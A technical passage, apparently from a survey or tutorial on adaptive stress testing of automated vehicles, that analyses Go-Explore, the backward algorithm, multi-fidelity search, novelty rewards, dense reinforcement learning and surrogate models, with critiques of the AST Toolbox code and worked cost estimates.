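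Go-Explore may well keep the wrong history in a cell. Koren and Kochenderfer replace a stored history if the new one has a better score or is shorter. The step number is part of the cell index, so all histories in a cell have the same length and only the score matters. If the score is the total reward so far, the history with the steady pedestrian is kept because its disturbances are more ordinary. The likelihood term then removes from the archive the unusual histories needed to reach a rare failure.

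Narrower bins make such collisions rarer, but they also stop the archive from grouping anything. The AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.go_explore* multiplies each number by 1,000 and drops the decimals, so most bins are 0.001 wide. If the six numbers each range from −1 to 1, there are about 6 × 10^19 possible cells per step, and almost every disturbance creates a new cell. The solver then sees a cell again only when it chooses that cell, so the count of times seen adds almost no information.

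With such narrow bins, the archive doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a first failure. The example failure needs five disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1. If the solver chooses cells without regard to the disturbances that led to them, about one cell in 100 at the relevant step was reached through the first two required disturbances. A rollout from such a cell has a one in 1,000 chance of producing the other three, so the overall probability is one in 100,000, the same as for blind search with the same sampling. The earlier total of 150 rollouts was possible only because each cell recorded how much progress the solver had made.

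Go-Explore found failures in a crosswalk scenario where tree search and the policy-gradient solver found none, as a later section describes. Tree search also used uniform draws in that experiment, so wide sampling alone cannot explain why Go-Explore did better than tree search. But Koren and Kochenderfer did not run plain uniform sampling as a control, so their results do not show how much the archive contributed. Anyone repeating the experiment should add that control, which needs almost no extra code.

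### Negative values as weights

Rewards in AST are normally zero or negative, and so are the value estimates. Using v_c directly as the weight W therefore ranks cells backwards. For example, if two cells have equal count factors and values of −100 and −300, dividing each value by their sum gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so the solver prefers the worse cell. Koren and Kochenderfer write that the solver selects cells with high values more often, but they do not give the correction this would require.

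The AST Toolbox code uses

$$W(c) = \frac{1}{\max(|v_c|,\, 1)}.$$

The two cells then have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, as intended. The code also gives zero weight to cells where the rollout has ended. The correction works only if no value is positive. With a failure bonus of 1,000, a cell just before a failure could have a value of about +990 and get the same low weight as a cell at −990. Leaving R_E at zero avoids this problem.

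The code's value updates are a more serious problem. A new cell's estimate starts at zero and changes only when the solver stores or updates a cell that follows it. The last cell of a rollout has no successors, so its estimate stays at zero and its reward never reaches the earlier cells. A collision and a miss therefore have the same effect on the weights. The code also passes back the estimate of the child it has just processed, while the published formula uses the best child.

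The weights favour cells with few steps left because only the likelihood penalties reach the earlier cells. With equal penalties at every step, the last cell before the end of a rollout gets about 34 times the weight of one 40 steps earlier. The count factor is too small to offset this, so many rollouts will start with little time left to cause a collision, or after the car has passed the crosswalk. Logging the starting step of each rollout will reveal the problem.

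The simplest workaround is to turn off the value weighting and keep only the counts, using the `use_score_weight` option in the AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.algos.go_explore module*. To repair the weighting instead, the engineer can start each new cell's estimate at its own reward and pass back the best child's estimate. Before the first failure, all estimates in a 50-step rollout will then lie between about −60,000 and −100,000, so they will have little effect on which cell is chosen.

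After the first failure, the cells' values will strongly affect which cells are chosen. Suppose 40 cells on the failing route have values near −100 and 10,000 others have values near −80,000. The 40 cells are then chosen about three quarters of the time. This helps refine the known failure but leaves few rollouts to look for others.

The repair also affects the sampler in the AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.envs.go_explore_ast_env*. The sampler picks a cell at random and accepts it with probability equal to its weight (including the count factor) divided by the largest weight recorded so far. After 10,000 rejections, it accepts any cell with a positive weight. The starting cell sets the recorded maximum at 4.46, so the sampler would almost always reject cells with values near −80,000, and most cells would be chosen by the 10,000-rejection rule, regardless of weight. Recomputing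 the maximum before each batch fixes this.

The code also appears to record some failures incorrectly. For each cell, it saves the simulator state from before the cell's disturbance. When the solver returns to that state, the code usually adds the disturbance to the recorded history, although the simulator has not applied it. A reported failure may therefore include a disturbance that never happened. The published experiments may have used different code, but anyone using this version should replay each reported failure from the start and check that the system still fails.

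### Returning to a cell

Go-Explore relies on the exact replay described earlier. If uncontrolled noise changes the outcome, the solver stores new disturbances under the wrong history. Replaying one long sequence about 20 times and comparing every output tests for this problem.

If the simulator allows it, restoring a saved state is faster than replaying the steps that led to it. Koren and Kochenderfer describe replay, whereas the AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.envs package* saves and restores states. If the simulator can't save states, the engineer has to write the replay. If it can, the engineer needs to test that restoring works by saving the state at step 30, running to the end, then restoring that state and applying the same disturbances again. The two endings should match exactly.

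Ecoffet and colleagues restored saved states in the video games and calculated that replay would have taken far more frames. With position-based cells, reaching the end of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge would have taken 1.5 billion frames instead of 58 million, or about 26 times as many. For level 11, it would have taken 151 billion instead of 582 million, or about 260 times as many. The routes to replay kept getting longer, while each new stretch of exploration stayed at 100 actions.

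In AST, the horizon limits the number of extra steps replay needs, because replay and exploration together never take more steps than one full rollout. If the starting cells are spread evenly over the rollout, replay roughly doubles the number of simulator steps compared with restoring saved states. The overhead is much larger if most starts come late. For example, a start at step 45 needs 45 steps of replay for five new ones. Researchers who publish step counts should therefore state whether the counts include replay.

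Some simulators cannot be made deterministic. The 2021 successor to Go-Explore, which learns to return to cells, would suit them in principle, but the solver would have to train a policy during the search and would still need cells that the policy can recognise.

### Choosing the bin width

Because each disturbance has six numbers, a small change in bin width greatly changes the number of cells. Three bins per number give 3^6 = 729 cells per step, and five bins give 15,625. A search of 5,000 full rollouts would average about seven visits per cell with three bins, but only about 0.3 with five. The bins can be finer for some numbers than for others. For example, five bins for each direction of the pedestrian's acceleration and two for each of the four sensor errors give 400 cells per step. Expressing the widths in standard deviations keeps them comparable when the variances differ.

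In the 2021 revision, Ecoffet and colleagues choose the resolution of their image cells automatically. They group a sample of recent frames under several candidate settings and pick the one with the highest value of

$$O = \frac{H}{\sqrt{|n/T - 1| + 1}},$$

where n is the number of cells produced and T is the target number. H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose T is 100. A setting with 100 cells and H = 0.9 scores 0.9. One with 400 cells and H = 0.98 scores only 0.49, and one with 25 cells and H = 0.95 scores 0.72. The formula penalises an excess of cells more heavily than a shortage.

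This formula is less useful for the AST index. Uniform sampling spreads disturbances evenly over equal bins of any width, so H hardly changes and T determines the result. Evenness becomes informative when the cells describe situations, because rollouts reach some situations much more often than others.

If the simulator exposes useful readings, the engineer can build cells from them with a setting in the Toolbox. Even without readings, the solver can calculate the pedestrian's speed and position by adding up the accelerations it has requested, provided the simulator applies them exactly. Dividing a 6-metre range of positions into half-metre bins and a 4 m/s range of speeds into 0.5 m/s bins gives 96 cells per step, or 4,800 over 50 steps. The engineer could add a coarse bin for the recent average sensor error, which also affects whether the car brakes.

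Such cells distinguish the steady pedestrian from the one who sped up, and they let the archive keep rare positions for further exploration. The engineer needs to know which quantities matter but not which values are dangerous, so these cells are easier to define than a reward based on distance to failure. For each cell, the archive should still store the most likely history that reaches it, judged by the history's total reward rather than its last step's reward.

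The share of new cells in each batch shows whether the bins are reasonable, and the Toolbox prints it after every update. If it stays near 100 per cent, the bins are probably too narrow. Memory may then run out, because each cell stores its whole history. With an average of 25 disturbances per cell, 2.5 million cells need about 3 gigabytes for the disturbances alone. If the share falls to almost zero before the solver has found a failure, the cells are probably too coarse, as they were in the first Pitfall runs.

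## Improving a known failure with the backward algorithm

Go-Explore and tree search often return failures full of disturbances that did nothing to cause them. The backward algorithm starts from one such failure and searches for more likely versions of it. It first trains a policy on the last moments before the collision, where nearly any disturbance still ends in a failure, and then works back towards the start of the rollout. It can also adapt a failure from a fast simulator to a detailed, slower one, which may avoid most of the slower simulation.

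### Learning a trajectory from its end

Salimans and Chen designed the backward algorithm for video games. It needs one *expert demonstration* (a recorded trajectory that succeeds) and a simulator that can return to any point on it. In AST, the demonstration is a known failure. The solver returns to a point on it by restoring a saved state or replaying the actions that led to it, as in Go-Explore.

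Let τ be the latest step at which a rollout may begin. It starts near the end of the demonstration, and training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a starting step at random from a short window that ends at τ, and put the simulator into the state that the demonstration had reached by then.
2. Let the policy choose every action from there to the end of the rollout.
3. Count the rollout as a success if it earns at least as much reward as the demonstration did over the same stretch.
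4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO. If the share of successes reaches a threshold ρ, move τ back by a fixed number of steps.

Training ends when τ reaches the beginning. By then the policy can match the demonstration without any help from it.

A recurrent policy needs a warm-up before each rollout, because its memory would otherwise be empty. Salimans and Chen run the network on the last few demonstration steps before the starting point and leave those steps out of the update, since the policy did not choose the actions. The warm-up is especially important in AST with a black-box simulator, where the policy's only information about the current state is its memory of past disturbances.

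Suppose Go-Explore finds a crosswalk collision at step 30, and its disturbances have an average Mahalanobis distance of 4.2, which is typical of uniform sampling, for a total of 126. The pedestrian's hard acceleration at steps 12 to 16 caused the collision, and the other 25 disturbances were irrelevant. When training starts at step 29, the car hits the pedestrian almost whatever the policy does, so the likelihood term determines which rollouts score best, and the policy learns to choose milder disturbances. When the starting point has moved back to step 17, the policy might cover the last 14 steps at an average distance of 1, which lowers the total to about 81. Once the starting point reaches the beginning, the five necessary disturbances still contribute 21 and the other 25 contribute 25, for a total of 46.

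Starting near a collision also prevents the early drift away from failure described in the section on sparse signals, because most rollouts in each batch fail.

### The blind cliff walk

Salimans and Chen show the backward algorithm's effect on training time with the *blind cliff walk*, the toy problem mentioned earlier. An agent must choose the correct one of two actions N times in a row, and a wrong choice ends the attempt. The only reward is at the far end, and the agent has to learn the correct action for each position separately.

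An agent that starts at the beginning and chooses at random needs 2^(N+1) − 2 steps on average, or about 2.1 million for N = 20.

With the backward algorithm, the agent starts one step from the end and learns the last choice first. When it starts k steps from the end, it already knows the last k − 1 choices and has to learn only one more. On average it makes one wrong choice, which costs one step, before an attempt that succeeds in k steps. If a single success is enough to learn the choice, the whole walk takes

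$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} (k+1) = \frac{N(N+3)}{2}$$

steps, which is 230 for N = 20. Doubling N to 40 raises this to 860, while the random search grows to about 2.2 trillion steps. A real policy-gradient solver needs more than one success per choice, but this only multiplies the total. With 100 successes per choice, the 20-step walk would take 23,000 steps.

Salimans and Chen tested this with a standard policy-gradient algorithm. They counted the steps it needed before it could solve the walk with 95 per cent probability, and averaged over 20 random seeds. The count grew roughly with the square of N when training started from demonstration states, and exponentially when every attempt started at the beginning.

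The quadratic scaling applies only to relearning a known path. In AST, another solver has to find the first failure, and the backward algorithm does not make that search any easier. The cliff walk is also an unusually easy case, because the agent always returns to exactly the states in which it trained. In a simulator with continuous disturbances, a policy that starts at step 20 will almost never reach the demonstration's exact state at step 25, so it has to handle similar states as well.

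### What happened on Montezuma's Revenge

The algorithm's best-known result came from Montezuma's Revenge in 2018. Salimans and Chen recorded a demonstration of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. They moved the starting point back whenever at least 20 per cent of the rollouts did as well as the demonstration. The finished policy scored 74,500, the highest published score at the time.

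The policy followed much of the demonstration but picked up more diamonds. At one point it also took a different route, using a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known. This is encouraging for AST, where the goal is to improve on the demonstration rather than to copy it.

The method's reliability was much less clear. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames. This was too much computation for Salimans and Chen to repeat, so they could not say how consistent the result was. When each action had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous one, the average score dropped to about 10,000. The policy's randomness also needed careful tuning, because too much ruined long rollouts and too little stopped the policy from trying alternatives. For Gravitar and Pitfall, they found no settings that worked all the way back to the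 start of the game.

Ecoffet and colleagues later obtained good scores on both games with a modified backward algorithm. They used ten demonstrations instead of one, choosing one at random for each rollout. They lowered the threshold to 10 per cent and included some rollouts from the true beginning throughout training. They also added *self-imitation learning*, which makes a recorded action more probable if it led to a higher return than predicted. In their robot-arm task, 198 of 200 training runs produced a reliable policy. Their network and demonstrations also differed from the originals, so it is unclear which change fixed the problem.

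Several demonstrations would be easy to use in AST too, because a search usually records many failures. The demonstrations should differ from one another, but Go-Explore failures often share most of their history. For the robot arm, Ecoffet and colleagues started with the shortest success, then repeatedly added the one that differed most from those already chosen, measured by the share of time steps with different actions. An engineer can apply the same measure to lists of disturbances.

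Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a case that training can't fix. A robot has to cross a busy highway, and a search that saves its progress after every lane will eventually find a lucky way through the traffic. But the traffic is different next time, so no policy can repeat the crossing reliably. AST mostly avoids this problem because the solver controls the traffic, and a lucky sequence still counts as a failure as long as it can be replayed.

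### A fixed budget for each starting point

Training until the policy matches the demonstration can take an unpredictable amount of time. When Koren and Kochenderfer brought the algorithm to AST in 2020, they instead trained for a small, fixed number of *epochs* at each step of the known failure, where an epoch is one batch of rollouts and one policy update. The algorithm then moves back whether or not the policy has matched the demonstration, so the engineer knows the total number of updates in advance.

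They describe the procedure as hill-climbing, a search through trajectories similar to the one it starts from. It is therefore good at removing needless disturbances but poor at discovering a different kind of collision. If the known failure involves a pedestrian who lunges at the car, the result will probably be a gentler lunge, even if a collision with a pedestrian who drifts slowly off course would be more likely.

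Despite the fixed budget, all of their crosswalk experiments showed an improvement, and a later section compares the gains. Koren's thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, claims only that the algorithm can "often" make failures more likely. There is reason for this caution, because Salimans and Chen also tried a fixed schedule and found that difficult games needed one that responded to the policy's progress.

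This is because low success rates compound as the start moves back. Suppose that each move adds one disturbance that the policy gets right one time in ten. If the policy succeeded in 20 per cent of rollouts before the move, it succeeds in 2 per cent afterwards, and a batch of 100 rollouts has an 87 per cent chance of containing a success. If it succeeded in only 1 per cent before the move, the rate drops to 0.1 per cent and the chance to about 10 per cent, and the next move is harder still. The algorithm can still find a failure that tolerates imprecise disturbances, but it may lose one that depends on exact timing.

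Koren and Kochenderfer ran each solver for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500, and then ran the backward algorithm for 100 iterations with a batch size of 5,000, ten times as large. For a 50-step failure, 100 iterations allow only two updates per starting point.

The AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.backward_algorithm* allows up to ten epochs per starting point by default, and moves back sooner if a single rollout matches the demonstration's total reward. Requiring one success in a batch is much weaker than requiring 20 per cent. One success is enough if the engineer only wants a better failure, because they can save the best rollout, but it doesn't ensure that the policy can repeat it.

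Three details are worth checking before using this code:

- An overall limit on epochs is divided among the starting points, with at least one epoch each. With a limit of 100, a 30-step failure gets three epochs per start. A 150-step failure gets one, and training stops with the first 50 disturbances untouched.
- The code puts the demonstration's earlier disturbances and rewards in front of each rollout, which makes the totals comparable. It then passes the combined rollout to the policy update, whereas Salimans and Chen exclude the demonstration steps.
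- The file has no warm-up for a recurrent network's memory.

The code also has an option to skip the last few steps of the failure. This saves simulation time if the replay shows that the collision was already unavoidable before those steps.

### Starting from a failure in a cheap simulator

Searching directly in a detailed simulator takes a lot of computation, because a solver may need tens of thousands of steps to find its first failure. Koren and colleagues (2021) instead run the first search in a *low-fidelity* simulator, which is simplified and takes less computation. They then use the failure it finds as the demonstration in the *high-fidelity* simulator, the detailed one whose results matter.

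The same disturbances may cause a collision in one simulator and a near miss in the other. The usual test moves the start back once the policy matches the demonstration's total reward. If the replayed demonstration ends in a near miss, that total includes the penalty for missing, so the policy can beat it with another near miss under slightly milder disturbances. The 2021 version therefore moves the start back as soon as training finds any failure, however unlikely. This also saves high-fidelity steps, because the policy doesn't have to match the demonstration's total reward first. The AST Toolbox code still compares total rewards, so anyone using it across two simulators has to change the test.

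Some low-fidelity failures are *spurious*, meaning they exist only because the simulator is inaccurate, and the detailed simulator may have no similar failure. To avoid spending the whole budget on one of these, the algorithm rejects a demonstration after moving back five times without finding a failure. The engineer can then try another.

The rejection rule may also discard real failures. If each move covers one step of 0.1 seconds, five moves reach back only half a second. A pedestrian who accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for half a second shifts by 12.5 centimetres. If the replayed failure missed by half a metre, the same acceleration would have to begin a full second before the collision, and the algorithm would reject the demonstration before searching back that far. Changes to the sensor errors might close part of the gap. It would be safer to set the size of each move in seconds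 of simulated time and to make it larger when the replay misses by more. A rejected demonstration is best kept on file as unconfirmed, since rejection shows only that a short search found nothing.

### Four differences in fidelity

Koren and colleagues tested the method on versions of the crosswalk scenario in which the two simulators differed in one respect:

- *Time step.* The low-fidelity simulator ran for 10 steps of 0.5 seconds, and the high-fidelity one for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Each disturbance from the cheap failure was held for five steps.
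- *Dynamics.* The low-fidelity simulator rounded its state variables to one decimal place.
- *Tracker.* The low-fidelity car had no filter to smooth its noisy measurements of the pedestrian.
- *Perception.* The high-fidelity car used a simulated laser scanner to build a map of occupied space. The low-fidelity car received the pedestrian's position and velocity with noise added.

They ran the backward algorithm with an untrained policy and, where possible, with the policy network from the low-fidelity search. They could not reuse that network in the perception study because the two simulators took different sets of noise values. The baseline was a direct search in the high-fidelity simulator with a policy-gradient solver. The table gives the number of high-fidelity steps each method needed to find a failure, along with the computation used by the preliminary search.

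| Difference | Low-fidelity steps | Backward, untrained policy | Backward, loaded policy | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Dynamics | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| Tracker | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| Perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 135,000 |

With an untrained policy, the method saved between 56 and 95 per cent of the high-fidelity steps. The largest saving came in the perception study, where the simulators differed most. Direct search was also slowest in that study, so there were more steps to save. Loading the old policy raised the saving to 94 per cent in the dynamics and tracker studies but helped much less in the time-step study.

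The final rewards varied much less than the amount of computation the methods used. In the time-step, dynamics and tracker studies, every method ended with a failure whose reward was between about −730 and −820, so the searches that used less computation did not end with much worse failures.

None of these failures looks likely, though. If the studies used the same variances as the earlier crosswalk experiments, a total of −730 over 50 steps means an average Mahalanobis distance of nearly 15 per disturbance, compared with 2.35 for ordinary draws from the crosswalk model and about 11 for an untrained policy with a standard deviation of 1. The step counts therefore measure how quickly each method finds any failure, likely or not. An engineer who wants a likely one should run the backward algorithm again, this time entirely in the high-fidelity simulator, with the new failure as the demonstration.

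Koren and colleagues also tried the method on DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator, using the simple crosswalk simulator as the low-fidelity one. The method found a failure after 4,060 high-fidelity steps, which took 10 hours. They ran no direct search for comparison, so this run shows that the method can work with an industrial simulator but not how much simulation time it saves.

### When the cheap search pays for itself

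Counting only high-fidelity steps treats the preliminary search as free. Let H be the number of steps that direct search needs in the high-fidelity simulator, h the number that the backward algorithm needs there, and L the number of low-fidelity steps. If a low-fidelity step costs c times as much as a high-fidelity step, the combined method is cheaper when

$$h + cL < H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c < \frac{H-h}{L}.$$

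For the time-step study with an untrained policy, this gives (44,800 − 19,760) / 25,600, or about 0.98. The same calculation gives the other limits.

| Difference | Highest c, untrained policy | Highest c, loaded policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Dynamics | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Tracker | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Perception | 1.29 | not possible |

In the tracker study, searching the low-fidelity simulator first saves computation only if each of its steps takes less than about a quarter as much computation as a step in the detailed simulator. This is because the low-fidelity search took 112,000 steps, two and a half times as many as searching the detailed simulator directly.

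The time-step study shows that simulating in larger steps may save little computation. If both simulators do the same work per step, c is 1, and the untrained policy needs 45,360 steps in all, slightly more than the 44,800 of direct search. Loading the policy reduces the total to 40,830, only 9 per cent less than direct search. Rounding the state variables or removing a simple filter wouldn't reduce the computation per step much either. These case studies imitate the disagreements between real simulators, but they provide little evidence of how much the simulators differ in computation.

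That difference can be very large. The DriveSim run averaged about 8.9 seconds per step. If the faster simulator took 10 milliseconds per step, c would be about 0.001, far below every limit in the table. With the tracker study's step counts, direct search would take 110 hours at DriveSim's speed. The backward algorithm would take 46 hours, plus 19 minutes for the initial search in the faster simulator.

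Spurious failures make the preliminary search more expensive. Suppose a share s of the low-fidelity failures is spurious, each rejection uses R high-fidelity steps, and every new candidate needs a fresh cheap search. The method then pays only if

$$h + \frac{s}{1-s}R + \frac{cL}{1-s} < H.$$

The 2021 study doesn't report how many steps it typically takes to reject a candidate. If it took 5,000 steps and half the candidates were spurious, the limit in the dynamics study would fall from 0.59 to 0.25. One low-fidelity search often finds several distinct failures, which reduces the search steps needed per candidate. An engineer can also reuse a low-fidelity failure when the car's software changes. If one failure served five versions and saved as many steps each time, the limit in the tracker study would rise from 0.23 to 1.17.

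### Loaded policies and missing failures

The columns for loaded policies exclude attempts that found no failure. Koren and colleagues report several other cases in which a loaded policy never found a failure but an untrained one did. A policy fully trained in the less detailed simulator often has a very small spread, so it adapts slowly if the detailed simulator needs a somewhat different disturbance. Resetting the spread while keeping the rest of the network may help.

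Trying the loaded policy first is likely to save steps if you can give up on it early, but usually not if it needs a long trial. In the dynamics study, the loaded policy needed 2,840 steps and the untrained policy 13,320. With a cut-off of 5,000 steps, followed by a fresh start if necessary, trying the loaded policy first takes fewer steps on average unless it fails more than about 68 per cent of the time. In the time-step study, the loaded policy needed 15,230 steps, so a cut-off of 5,000 would have stopped it too early. With a cut-off of 20,000, trying it first would take more steps on average if it failed more than about 18 per cent of the time.

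A more serious limitation is that the low-fidelity simulator may lack some failures altogether. Suppose the car's camera misses pedestrians in low sunlight. A simulator that gives the car a position with some random noise models neither the sun nor the camera, so its failures will not lead the search to this one. The backward algorithm stays close to its demonstration, so it is unlikely to find the failure later. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that favouring low-fidelity failures could make some high-fidelity failures harder to find. It makes sense to reserve part of the high-fidelity budget for direct search, especially for components that the low-fidelity simulator leaves out.

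The study also reports no repeat runs or random seeds, so each step count may come from a single search. Suppose, pessimistically, that a search has the same chance of finding its first failure at every step. Search durations would then vary so much that a method would beat an equally good one by at least the margin in the time-step study (19,760 against 44,800 steps) about 31 per cent of the time, and by at least the margin in the perception study about 4 per cent of the time.

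Real searches probably vary less than this, because a solver learns as it goes. The direct searches in the first three studies appear to use the same high-fidelity simulator, and they took 44,800, 46,800 and 44,800 steps. If they were separate runs, direct search is fairly consistent, but the first three rows of the table then compare the backward algorithm with essentially one baseline. There is no similar evidence about how much the backward algorithm varies. The large savings from loaded policies and in the perception study are unlikely to be luck alone. Repeating each search five times would give a much better estimate of the real saving for the untrained policies in the other three studies, and would take little compute in a simulator as simple as the crosswalk.

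## Other remedies: novelty rewards, selective training data and learned proposals

Tree search, Go-Explore and the backward algorithm need exact replay, and a policy-gradient solver needs a distance measure to guide it to its first failure. An engineer who has neither a replayable simulator nor a good distance measure can still change the solver's reward, the steps it trains on, or where it searches next.

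None of these methods solves the AST problem as posed, because none maximises the likelihood of a failure.

| Method | Needs, besides ordinary rollouts | Looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty reward | Readings of the simulator's state | Any failure |
| Training on critical moments | A test for whether a crash is possible, and a probability model | The overall crash rate |
| Adaptive surrogate model | Many recorded tests of a similar system | Many failures |
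| Hardest conditions first | A guess about which conditions are hardest | Any failure |
| Language model | A robustness value and named inputs | Any failure |

The papers below on novelty, surrogates, hard conditions and language models compare their methods with random testing or other failure searches, but not with an AST solver. Their results therefore don't show whether these methods would beat one.

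An engineer can turn a failure found by any of these methods into a more probable one without replaying it exactly. The engineer moves every disturbance towards its expected value in small steps, runs each version several times because of the noise, and keeps the mildest version that still fails often.

### Rewarding unfamiliar situations

A novelty reward, also called intrinsic motivation, is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Go-Explore was meant to improve on this method. The simplest kind counts visits to each state and gives a bonus of, for example, 1/√n on the nth visit, so the first visit gets 1 and the hundredth gets 0.1. (Go-Explore uses similar counts to choose cells.) But counting works only if states repeat. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divided each variable of a small navigation game into 100 bins, and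 12 hours of testing reached about one in every 10^18 cells. With cells this small, nearly every state is new, so the counts barely distinguish one state from another.

They use a prediction error instead. One neural network, T, has random weights that never change. A second network, P, trains to reproduce T's output for every state the search visits. The novelty of a state s is

$$\lVert T(s) - P(s) \rVert^2.$$

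The error is small for familiar states, because P was trained on similar ones, and large for unfamiliar states. A rollout's novelty score, ν, is its average error.

Their tool, CureFuzz, chooses starting states and leaves the rest of the rollout alone. It keeps a collection of starts, picks one with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-aG} + e^{b\nu} + c\,d,$$

changes it slightly and runs the result. G is the return that the tested controller earned on its own task, and d measures how far the final state moves after a small change to the start. The constants a, b and c set the balance. CureFuzz therefore favours starts where the controller did badly, where the rollout was unfamiliar, or where the outcome is unstable. The simulator has to accept a starting state and reveal its state as it runs.

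The experiment covered five controllers, including two that drive a car in the CARLA simulator, and He and colleagues repeated each 12-hour search five times. On one of the driving controllers, CureFuzz found 295 crashes on average. MDPFuzz, an earlier tool that concentrates on starts likely to crash, found 120, and CureFuzz without its novelty score found 46. The comparison with and without the novelty score is better evidence for novelty, because MDPFuzz may have found fewer crashes partly because it ran fewer tests. Its own calculations take almost a second per test, against less than a hundredth of a second for CureFuzz.

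The crash counts also overstate how varied the failures are. On an aircraft collision avoidance system, the 268 crashes CureFuzz found fell into only 17 cells of the finest grid.

A novelty reward typically fails by moving the search away from areas where it should stay. In the navigation game, a competing tool found 185 crashes and CureFuzz found 85, because the competing tool concentrated on the edge of the playing area, where crashes were common. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* later measured how many tests each method needs to find its first failure. On a pole-balancing task, CureFuzz needed 2,183 tests on average, compared with 492 for random testing. Every successful run of that task earns the same return, so G gave CureFuzz no guidance. CureFuzz also did slightly worse than random testing on a lunar lander task, but better on the other two tasks.

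These figures appear to leave out the 2,000 passing tests that CureFuzz received as preparation. At the pole-balancing controller's failure rate, 2,000 random tests would contain about 4.5 failures on average, so the preparation alone would nearly always have produced at least one.

In an AST solver, the engineer would add a multiple of the novelty to the reward at each step. This bonus must outweigh the likelihood penalty for getting somewhere new. In the crosswalk scenario, raising the average Mahalanobis distance from 2.35 to 4 lowers the reward by 1.65 per step, so a smaller bonus would change little. The engineer should leave the bonus out when ranking failures, or a strange failure could outrank a likelier one. If no simulator readings are available, the solver can measure only the novelty of its own disturbances. It can then keep earning the bonus indefinitely by generating new patterns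 of sensor noise that make no difference to the car.

### Training only on critical moments

In the highway experiment by Feng and colleagues, ordinary PPO learned nothing, and 99.3 per cent of the steps were uneventful. Their remedy, *dense reinforcement learning*, deletes the uneventful steps from the training data and joins the critical ones. If a crash was possible only during steps 28 to 32 of a 50-step rollout, the solver trains on a rollout of five steps. Under the assumptions of Liu and Feng's theorem, training on only the informative 0.7 per cent of the data cuts the variance of the gradient estimate at least 143-fold.

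The engineer has to supply a test that identifies critical moments, for example by checking whether any plausible move by a nearby vehicle could cause a crash within a few seconds. This test is in effect a rough measure of distance to failure. But its output is only yes or no, so it is easier to write than a distance that falls steadily towards a crash.

The method doesn't need replay, so it can also be used on a real car, which can't be returned to a saved state halfway through a test. Feng and colleagues tested a car running the Autoware driving system on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic.

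They report that evaluation became 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient. At the lower figure, the highway estimate would need 190,000 rollouts instead of 190 million ordinary ones. Michigan Engineering (2023) attributes the saving to test vehicles meeting more of the rare events in less time.

This gain concerns a different problem from AST, though. Feng and colleagues aim for an unbiased estimate of the crash rate. Their test environment makes dangerous behaviour more common, and the estimate corrects for this. If a driver cuts in with probability 0.001 in real traffic and 0.1 in the test, a crash that follows counts as one hundredth of a crash. The efficiency figure therefore measures how quickly the estimate becomes precise, whereas an AST user wants to know how quickly the search finds a likely failure.

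The two problems are still closely related. An ideal environment for estimating the crash rate would produce crashes in proportion to their natural probability, so the most likely crash would also occur most often. An engineer could pick the most probable of the recorded crashes, but there would be no search for a more probable one. The PPO baseline in the highway experiment had no likelihood term, so it doesn't help to compare the two approaches.

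The main danger is a slow build-up, such as small sensor errors that accumulate over 20 steps before the pedestrian leaves the kerb. Each step looks harmless, so the test marks it as uneventful and the solver never learns to choose those errors. An engineer who adapts the method to AST also has to decide which disturbances to use in the deleted steps, because they still count towards the likelihood of the failure. The simplest choice is to hold them at their expected values, which reduces the crosswalk search from 300 numbers to 30 if only five steps are critical.

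### Predicting failures with an adaptive surrogate

A *surrogate model* predicts from the starting state whether the system will fail, so that the engineer can spend real tests on promising starts. The difficulty is that the training data usually come from some other system. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, a group that includes Feng, correct the model as the tests come in. (Some of them had already combined dense reinforcement learning with adaptive testing for automated vehicles.)

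One method uses a learned model of failure probability to choose which starts to test. It draws a candidate start from the natural distribution and, with a small probability ε, tests it regardless of the model's prediction. Otherwise it keeps drawing until the model predicts a failure probability above a threshold, usually 0.5, and tests that start. It retrains the model on the results after every 5,000 tests. Uncontrolled noise is less of a problem here than in Go-Explore, because the model predicts a probability of failure and the method never has to reproduce a particular rollout.

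The experiment used three simulated tasks: predators chasing prey, a navigation game and a walking robot. Yang and colleagues trained the initial model on up to a million recorded tests of a different version of the controller, or of a controller trained by a different algorithm. They then ran 150,000 tests and measured *average precision*, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model ranks failing starts above the others. It rose from 0.08 to 0.16 for the predators, from 0.12 to 0.59 for the navigation game and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the robot.

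Some mature systems fail too rarely to supply the required data. At the highway crash rate measured by Feng and colleagues, a million random rollouts would have only about a one in seven chance of containing even one crash. The recorded tests would have to come from an older or weaker version of the system that still fails fairly often.

Sampling candidates can also take a lot of computation. In the predator task, a candidate is the first five frames of a 50-frame simulation. If one candidate in 100 passes the threshold, finding it takes about 500 frames, ten times as many as a full simulation.

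A surrogate tends to narrow the search to failures it already predicts. In the predator results with ε at 0.05, the share of predicted failures that were real rose from 6 to 32 per cent during testing, but the share of all failures that the surrogate predicted fell from 56 to 14 per cent. With no random tests, this second share fell to 10 per cent. For the walking robot, it fell from 41 to 4 per cent.

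Yang and colleagues point out that random tests guarantee full coverage eventually, but this can take a very long time. With ε at 0.05, only 7,500 of the 150,000 tests are chosen without the model. If a kind of failure occurs once in a million natural starts and the model doesn't recognise it, those tests have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

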